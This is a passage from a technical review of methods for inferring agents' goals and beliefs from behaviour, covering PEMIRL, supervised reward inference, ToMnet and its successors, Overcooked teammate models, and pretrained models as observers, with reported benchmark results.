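MandRIL needs training demonstrations grouped by task. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced PEMIRL, which needs neither that grouping nor known dynamics. One network turns a single demonstration into a short list of numbers, $m$, that describes the task. The reward and the policy both take $m$ as an input, so one reward network can serve every agent.

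PEMIRL trains these networks by adversarial IRL, running the policy for each $m$ in a simulator to produce rollouts. With this training alone, the system could ignore $m$ and learn one average reward, so Yu and colleagues add a term that increases the training objective when the first network can recover $m$ from the rollouts.

PEMIRL does all the rollouts it needs for inferring rewards during training, which takes about 32 million simulation steps for a simple maze. It can then infer a new agent's reward by passing one demonstration through the first network, without sampling the environment. It can also predict the agent's actions in the same environment with its existing policy. It needs more rollouts only to train a policy for a changed environment, which takes about 5.4 million steps in the maze. Gandhi and colleagues' objection that meta-IRL has to sample the environment therefore applies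 to training PEMIRL, but not to using it to infer a new agent's reward.

The maze test used 100 training tasks and 30 new ones, each with a different goal position. Scores closer to zero are better, and the expert scored −5.2. PEMIRL's policy scored −7.4, while adversarial IRL on the pooled demonstrations scored −18.2. A method that only copied behaviour scored −6.7, slightly better than PEMIRL.

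PEMIRL's reward became useful when the researchers moved a barrier to the other side of the maze. All the copied policies still headed the old way round and scored about −29. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored −9.0, while one trained on the pooled reward scored −29.1. In a similar test, a four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. The policy trained on PEMIRL's reward scored 153, compared with 331 for the expert and −76 for the pooled reward. That test had only two tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards, so it is weak evidence about generalising to new goals.

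### Predicting the reward directly

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, drop IRL's model of how an agent chooses. They train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it can take a new agent's trajectories and a state and predict the reward there. This removes the inner loop entirely and needs no simulator to infer a reward. (Their comparison of methods credits meta-IRL in general with the second advantage, which PEMIRL has but MandRIL doesn't.)

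The network can learn from behaviour on which ordinary IRL would fail. In one test, a robot arm only gestured towards an object's goal location, without picking the object up. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, where 1 means the object reached its goal. Training on the true reward gave 0.90, and methods that assume competent demonstrations scored 0 or less. The network also did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' learned planner on their own benchmark of biased agents, which suggests that learning a planner first added unnecessary difficulty.

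This approach requires a large set of known rewards. The standard set-up used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each, the score on a simple reaching task fell from 0.93 to 0.50, and on a harder pick-and-place task from 0.78 to 0.02. Such labels are easy to produce in a simulator but rarely exist for people or animals.

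*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also avoids fitting a new model for each person. Its transformer takes a few of a person's choices between pairs of answers as input and predicts the next choice without retraining. But someone has to ask the person to make those comparisons, so the method doesn't apply to passively observed behaviour.

| Method | Must know which recordings belong together | Environment in training | Environment to infer a new agent's reward |
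|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering by intention | No | Known dynamics | None, if the agent fits a cluster and the environment is the same |
| Hierarchical Bayes | Treats each recording as a separate task | Known dynamics, or a belief about them | The same |
| MandRIL | Yes | Known dynamics | Known dynamics |
| PEMIRL | No | Rollouts | None |
| Supervised reward inference | Yes, with their rewards | None, given reward labels | None |

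### Shared cars, changed minds and unfamiliar agents

In BIB, an agent's shape shows which trials belong to it. Real recordings may lack such a label. If two people share a car and each always drives to a different shop, the car's GPS log looks like that of one driver with no preference. Clustering can help, but only if the two drivers' trips differ in more than their destination.

A change of goal causes the same problem within one agent's record. If the agent that took blue eight times switches permanently to red, the separate estimate falls to 0.5 only after eight walks to red, because it pools walks from before and after the switch. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues allow for a driver who is shopping one day and rushing to work the next by assigning each trip to a cluster separately. But their method, like PEMIRL, assumes that the goal stays fixed during a trip.

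All of these methods also assume that new agents resemble the earlier ones. The hierarchical observer forecasts 0.98 after a single walk because the two earlier agents were very consistent. If the new agent chooses at random, the true probability is 0.5. This observer recovers quickly, because one walk to red rules out the consistent population and lowers the forecast to 0.5. A neural network may have no alternative to fall back on when a new agent differs from the earlier ones.

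Xu and colleagues' tests on new objects and new houses are encouraging, but the agents still had familiar kinds of goals, such as reaching an object or carrying it to another room. Yu and colleagues' new maze tasks differed from the training tasks only in where the goal was. Neither set of tests included an agent with a new kind of goal, such as staying as far as possible from every object.

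## Training an observer on many agents

Inverse planning and most IRL methods start from a hand-written rule for how goals produce actions. Amortised inference instead trains a network on recordings of many agents until it can predict a new agent's behaviour from a few examples. Training takes a lot of computation, but judging each new agent then takes a single pass through the network instead of a new round of planning.

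ToMnet is the best-known observer of this kind. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted it to revise its predictions while watching an agent, and thought the usual IRL algorithms required too much computation for that.

### ToMnet's three networks

ToMnet takes as input several of an agent's past trials and the current trial so far. It consists of three networks trained together.

The character network processes the past trials. It turns each trial $\tau_j$ into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together:

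$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_j f(\tau_j)$$

The result, called the character embedding, describes what is stable about the agent, such as a preference for blue.

The mental-state network takes the character embedding and the current trial so far, and produces a second embedding for things that can change during a trial. For example, if the corridor agent can see only one cell ahead, this embedding might reflect whether the agent has already found the blue object.

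The prediction network combines both embeddings with the current state. It outputs the probability of each possible next action, the probability that the agent will end up taking each object, and the cells the agent is likely to visit.

In each round of training, ToMnet receives some trials of one agent and part of another trial by the same agent, and predicts what happens next. For the next action, the loss is

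$$L = -\log \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t, e_{\text{char}}, e_{\text{mental}})$$

This is the log loss from behaviour cloning, except that the predicted policy depends on the embeddings, so one network can predict many agents. The other two predictions have similar losses. The recordings supply the correct answers for all three predictions, because they show what the agent did next, which object it took and where it went.

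After training, the network's weights contain what the agents have in common, and the embeddings contain what distinguishes one agent from another. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare the weights to a prior and the embeddings to a posterior.

### Random agents and goal-seekers

The first experiment tested whether the network would learn a sensible prior. Each agent in an 11 × 11 grid had fixed probabilities of moving up, down, left or right or staying put, and no goal at all. The researchers drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven they are. If an agent has taken an action $n$ times in $N$ observed steps, the correct probability that it will take that action next is

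$$\frac{n + \alpha}{N + 5\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, most agents nearly always repeat one action, so after one step up, the correct probability of another is 0.96. With $\alpha = 3$, agents are much less predictable, and the probability is 0.25. After training on 1,000 agents of one type, ToMnet's predictions for that type were close to the correct probabilities, but it predicted agents of a different type less well. When trained on a mixture of both types, it learned to infer which type it was observing.

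In the second experiment, the agents had goals. Each grid contained four objects and up to four walls in random positions, and taking any object ended the trial. Each agent strongly preferred one object, incurred a penalty of 0.01 per step, and planned its route optimally. After seeing one past trial, ToMnet's predictions for a new grid broadly matched what the agent did. It could also learn an agent's preference from just one step from each of several past trials. Even with no past trials, it predicted sensible behaviour, such as moving out of corners.

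The researchers then raised the step cost to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, so those agents generally went to the nearest object. If an agent had passed nearby objects to reach a distant one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek that object again from anywhere. ToMnet made this prediction with less confidence if the agent had taken the nearest object.

The corridor shows why this is the right response. Suppose 40 per cent of agents always go to blue, 40 per cent always go to red, and 20 per cent go to whichever is closer. An agent that walks from cell 2 to blue has passed up the closer object, so it must be one that always goes to blue. An agent that walks from cell 4 to blue may always go to blue or may go to the closer object, with odds of two to one in favour of the first. If this agent later starts from cell 1, the chance that it will go to blue is therefore only two-thirds.

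ToMnet learned this distinction from a population that included both kinds of agent, in changing layouts. The baselines adapted from ToMnet for BIB had no such population to learn from and relied on the closer-object shortcut.

### Trained agents it had not seen before

Real agents seldom plan perfectly, so Rabinowitz and colleagues next used agents that were themselves neural networks trained by RL. The agents had to reach a subgoal before taking their preferred object. Some were blind and had only a memory of their past actions and rewards. Others could see a 5 × 5 area around themselves but had no memory, and others had both sight and memory.

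ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on another 120. Each set came from only 30 separately trained networks, and the researchers turned each network into four agents by relabelling the objects it saw. The test was therefore less varied than one with 120 separately trained networks would have been. The test agents also had the same designs and tasks as the training agents.

The table shows the average loss on the held-out agents with different parts of ToMnet in use. Lower is better.

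| Networks used | Next action | Object taken | Cells visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Prediction and character | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Prediction and mental state | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A loss of 1.12 on the next action means that ToMnet typically assigned a probability of about 0.33 to the action the agent took. With all three networks, this probability rose to 0.48, compared with 0.2 for guessing. Past trials helped most in predicting which object the agent would take, as expected if they reveal its preference. When the researchers gave the complete ToMnet the character embeddings of the wrong agents, its loss on the next action rose to 1.69, slightly worse than guessing.

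### Acting on false beliefs

An agent with limited sight can be wrong about where things are. The Sally-Anne test is a classic way to check whether children understand this. A child watches one person put an object somewhere and leave, then watches another person move it. The child then has to say where the first person thinks the object is.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the Sally-Anne false-belief test for ToMnet. An agent saw its preferred object, then moved away to reach a subgoal. When it got there, the objects sometimes changed places. If the agent could see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back to the object's old position, but a swap out of sight didn't affect its next move.

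ToMnet predicted this pattern, even though its own input showed the whole grid, including the object's new position. It somewhat overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent. Surprisingly, it did about as well when its training recordings contained no such changes.

This shows that ToMnet's predictions depended on what the agent had been able to see, but not that the network contained anything as definite as a belief about the object's location. To make ToMnet infer beliefs explicitly, the researchers trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and used these reports as labels. ToMnet learned to predict new agents' reports, including false ones, from their behaviour alone. But the reports had no influence on what the agents did, and such labels don't exist for most real agents. The researchers expected that this method would not scale.

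### What ToMnet needs

ToMnet never sees a reward, runs no rollouts of its own, and doesn't assume that agents are optimal. But it has other requirements:

- A full view of the state and of the agent's actions. Rabinowitz and colleagues did not test an observer with a partial view.
- Past trials grouped by agent. The network doesn't need to know who the agent is, but it must know which trials belong together.
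- A large and varied population that resembles the agents it will meet later. For the agents with goals, training used 2 million batches of 16 examples.
- Labels for beliefs, if it is to report them.

The third requirement will rule out this approach for many people. A biologist with recordings of six animals has far too little data, and simulated animals would help only if they behaved like the real ones. Simulating them also requires assuming how goals produce actions, which this approach was meant to avoid.

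### Predicting well without revealing a goal

Training optimizes ToMnet only for accurate predictions, so it can be a mistake to read a correct prediction as the agent's goal. In one test grid, an agent that preferred the pink object was shut in a chamber with the blue one. ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would take the blue object, since this ended the trial and avoided further per-step penalties.

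The training recordings may also fail to separate two goals. If blue is always at the right-hand end of the corridor, an agent that wants to reach blue behaves the same as one that wants to reach the right-hand end. What the network predicts when blue is moved to the left-hand end then depends on how it happens to generalise.

The embeddings can contain information about goals, but researchers have to identify it. When Rabinowitz and colleagues limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object formed visible clusters, which the researchers could recognise because they already knew each agent's preference. The embedding for the RL-trained agents needed eight numbers, and the researchers saw little structure in it until they added a penalty that forced the network to compress the embedding. The compressed embedding separated agents by type and by favourite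 object. It also divided the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise, a behavioural difference unrelated to the agents' goals.

Predicting actions can still be enough when the goal is the main difference between agents. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained a helper that could take a penalty to open a shortcut through a wall for another agent. The helper first saw the opening steps of four past trials. Its average score was −4.82 when it ignored those steps and −4.48 when the researchers told it the agent's goal. Training it beforehand to predict the agent's actions gave −4.59, and so did training it on goal labels. The agents were of only four kinds, each seeking a different object, and the layouts kept changing, so a network could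 hardly predict their actions well without capturing the goal.

### Separate outputs for beliefs and desires

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent's goals and beliefs readable by giving them separate outputs. The agents are simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. Each agent has fixed preferences and a list of places it believes are open. All the places are open, so the only mistake an agent can make about them is to think that one is closed. In each trial, the agent picks a category, then a place in that category that it believes is open, and takes close to the shortest route there.

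The model makes its prediction in three steps:

1. From ten past trials, one network estimates the agent's preferences.
2. The model compares these trials with five recent ones to estimate which places the agent believes are closed. For instance, an agent that has stopped visiting its usual café may think it has shut.
3. A final network predicts the destination from the estimated preferences, the estimated beliefs and the path so far.

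The last network gets information about the past trials only through the estimates of preferences and beliefs, which is why the researchers call the design a bottleneck.

The model was trained on 2,040 trials from 15 agents, and the simulator supplied labels for the preferences, beliefs and destination in every trial. It therefore needs far more information in training than ToMnet, but once trained it works from trajectories alone.

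The table shows how often each method ranked the true destination first in new trials by the same 15 agents. Choosing at random would be right 4 per cent of the time. The informed planner is a Bayesian inverse planner that is given the map and assumes that agents take nearly shortest routes, as they do in the simulator. It estimates each agent's preferences from that agent's past destinations. The third column shows the results for a network that had the same inputs and labels as the structured model but no bottleneck.

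| Share of path seen | Current path only | Same labels, no bottleneck | Structured model | Informed planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23.5 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| 50% | 28.0 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 34.8 |
| 60% | 30.2 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 38.1 |
| 90% | 51.5 | 48.8 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| 100% | 44.4 | 47.9 | 55.6 | 93.1 |

Halfway along the path, the structured model was slightly more accurate than the planner. With new agents, however, the planner was right 40.4 per cent of the time at that point, and the structured model 36.1 per cent.

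The gap at the end of the path is striking, because by then the agent has arrived and its last recorded position is its goal. Doering and colleagues explain that their networks average over all the steps, which reduces the influence of the last one. The planner doesn't have this problem, because it assumes nearly shortest routes and a complete route usually fits only one destination. A different way of combining the steps might close much of the gap, so the result is better evidence about this design than about learned observers in general.

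It is also doubtful whether the bottleneck itself improves accuracy. In a separate comparison with five training runs per model instead of three, the structured model averaged 19.6 per cent and the version without a bottleneck averaged 25.3 per cent. Doering and colleagues therefore say the bottleneck's main benefit is that its estimates can be edited.

### Editing an inferred desire or belief

Nobody knows which numbers in a ToMnet embedding to change to represent an agent with a different goal. In the structured model, a researcher can replace the estimated preferences or beliefs and rerun the last network.

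Halfway along an agent's path, Doering and colleagues replaced its preferences with those typical of another category of destination. If the agent seemed to be going to class, for example, they gave it the preferences of someone looking for food. The predicted probability of a destination in the new category rose by about 15 percentage points on average. It rose by 34 points when they used artificial preferences for that category alone.

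The researchers then marked the agent's actual destination as closed in its estimated beliefs, and the other places in that category as open. The predicted probability of the destination fell by only 1.5 points for familiar agents and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, an agent with that belief would never go there, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The last network had evidently learned to rely mostly on preferences and the path. Removing beliefs from the model changed its accuracy by less than one point.

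As a stricter test, they made the same kind of edit in the simulator and checked where the agent then went. The edited model's top prediction matched the agent's destination in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, and its top five predictions included it in 33 to 47 per cent. Both edits therefore give some information about what the agent would do, but not enough to rely on in a single case.

The model estimated agents' beliefs poorly. It was right about 76 per cent of the time when judging whether an agent believed a place was open, but answering "open" every time would have been right 86.5 per cent of the time, because agents believed that only 13.5 per cent of places were closed. The F1 score for detecting places believed closed is more informative. It was 0.33 on the validation data and 0.39 on the test data, compared with 0.24 for answering "closed" every time.

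Doering and colleagues attribute this weakness largely to false beliefs being rare in the training data. When they added trials in which agents believed that more places were closed, the F1 score rose to 0.52. But false beliefs were more common in the new test data too, and answering "closed" every time would score 0.46 on it. The higher score is therefore not good evidence that the model had improved at detecting false beliefs.

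### Observers that are part of a team

A member of a team can't watch from above as ToMnet does, and its own actions affect what the others do. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) adapted ToMnet to this situation in *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which two agents make and serve soup. The observer sees only what its own agent sees. It learned from 21,000 trials by 21 pairs of trained agents, with labels showing which parts of the task each agent's reward favoured or penalised. A second network used the observer's embeddings to plan.

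When the agent had four past trials with its teammate's type, it averaged 23.5 points per trial, where each soup is worth 20. It averaged 14.2 when its plans depended only on its own role, and pairs that had trained together averaged 42.0. Without past trials, the agent had to learn about its teammate during play and averaged 12.5, no better than when it ignored the teammate. The teammates came from the population used in training, so the test did not include new kinds of teammate.

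Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use the observer to choose among policies trained in advance. They group training partners by how well they play together and train one policy for each group. During a cooking game, their agent predicts what its partner will do next, such as picking up an onion, and uses these predictions to decide which group the partner most resembles. With new partners, this method did at least as well as a single general policy in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the agents had a limited view. In the hardest kitchen, its advantage grew as the number of training partners rose from 5 to 75.

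The observer learned from labels for 44 kinds of intention, but replacing those labels with the game's six basic actions reduced the team's score only slightly. As in Keurulainen and colleagues' experiment, predicting actions was nearly enough for an observer that only had to choose a helpful response.

*ToM2Vec* (2026) also trains agents to represent their partners in *Overcooked*. As a partner walks towards the dishes, the agent gives more weight to explanations that involve dishes and less to those that involve onions. The paper also reports that its method did best of those it compared on a Sally-Anne test in which cupboards hide their contents.

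### Pretrained models as observers

An observer can use a large language or vision model instead of training on a population of agents. The model has already learned about what people do and why from a great deal of text and video, so the observer can show it a recording and ask what the person wants.

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025) tests whether models can infer a person's goal from recordings made by wearable devices, such as smart glasses. The benchmark contains 29 hours of recordings from 348 people, and the goal is known in each case. When choosing the goal from a list, the best model was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for people. When the models had to state the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55 per cent of the time. These scores are from October 2025, and models have improved a great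 deal since then, so current ones would probably do better.

The two tasks use different measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a list of possible goals clearly makes the problem easier. Inverse planning has the same advantage when a researcher writes the list. In *IntentVLM* (2026), a vision-language model writes it instead. One part of the system proposes several goals that could explain a video, and another picks the most probable. Nobody has to supply a planner or the dynamics, but the probabilities come from the model's training rather than an explicit assumption that a user can check.

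*AutoToM* keeps that assumption explicit. The 2026 review *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* lists LIMP, another method that combines a pretrained model with inverse planning.

Beliefs are also becoming easier to infer without labels. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to infer beliefs that help predict an agent's actions. Its belief predictions were often among the best on standard tests, even against methods trained on belief labels. Editing the inferred beliefs also changed the predicted actions systematically. Those tests involve a single step and only a few possible beliefs, so they are much simpler than following someone through a day.

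Accurate forecasts are no better a guide to goals when the observer is a pretrained model. In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) have a language model watch two rock-paper-scissors players and identify their strategies from a list of 19. They score its forecasts of how often each player will win, and separately record whether it names the right strategies. The second measure is necessary because some strategies lead to identical results. If one player chooses at random, each player wins a third of the games on average, whatever the other player does, so an observer could forecast the win rates perfectly without knowing the other player's strategy.
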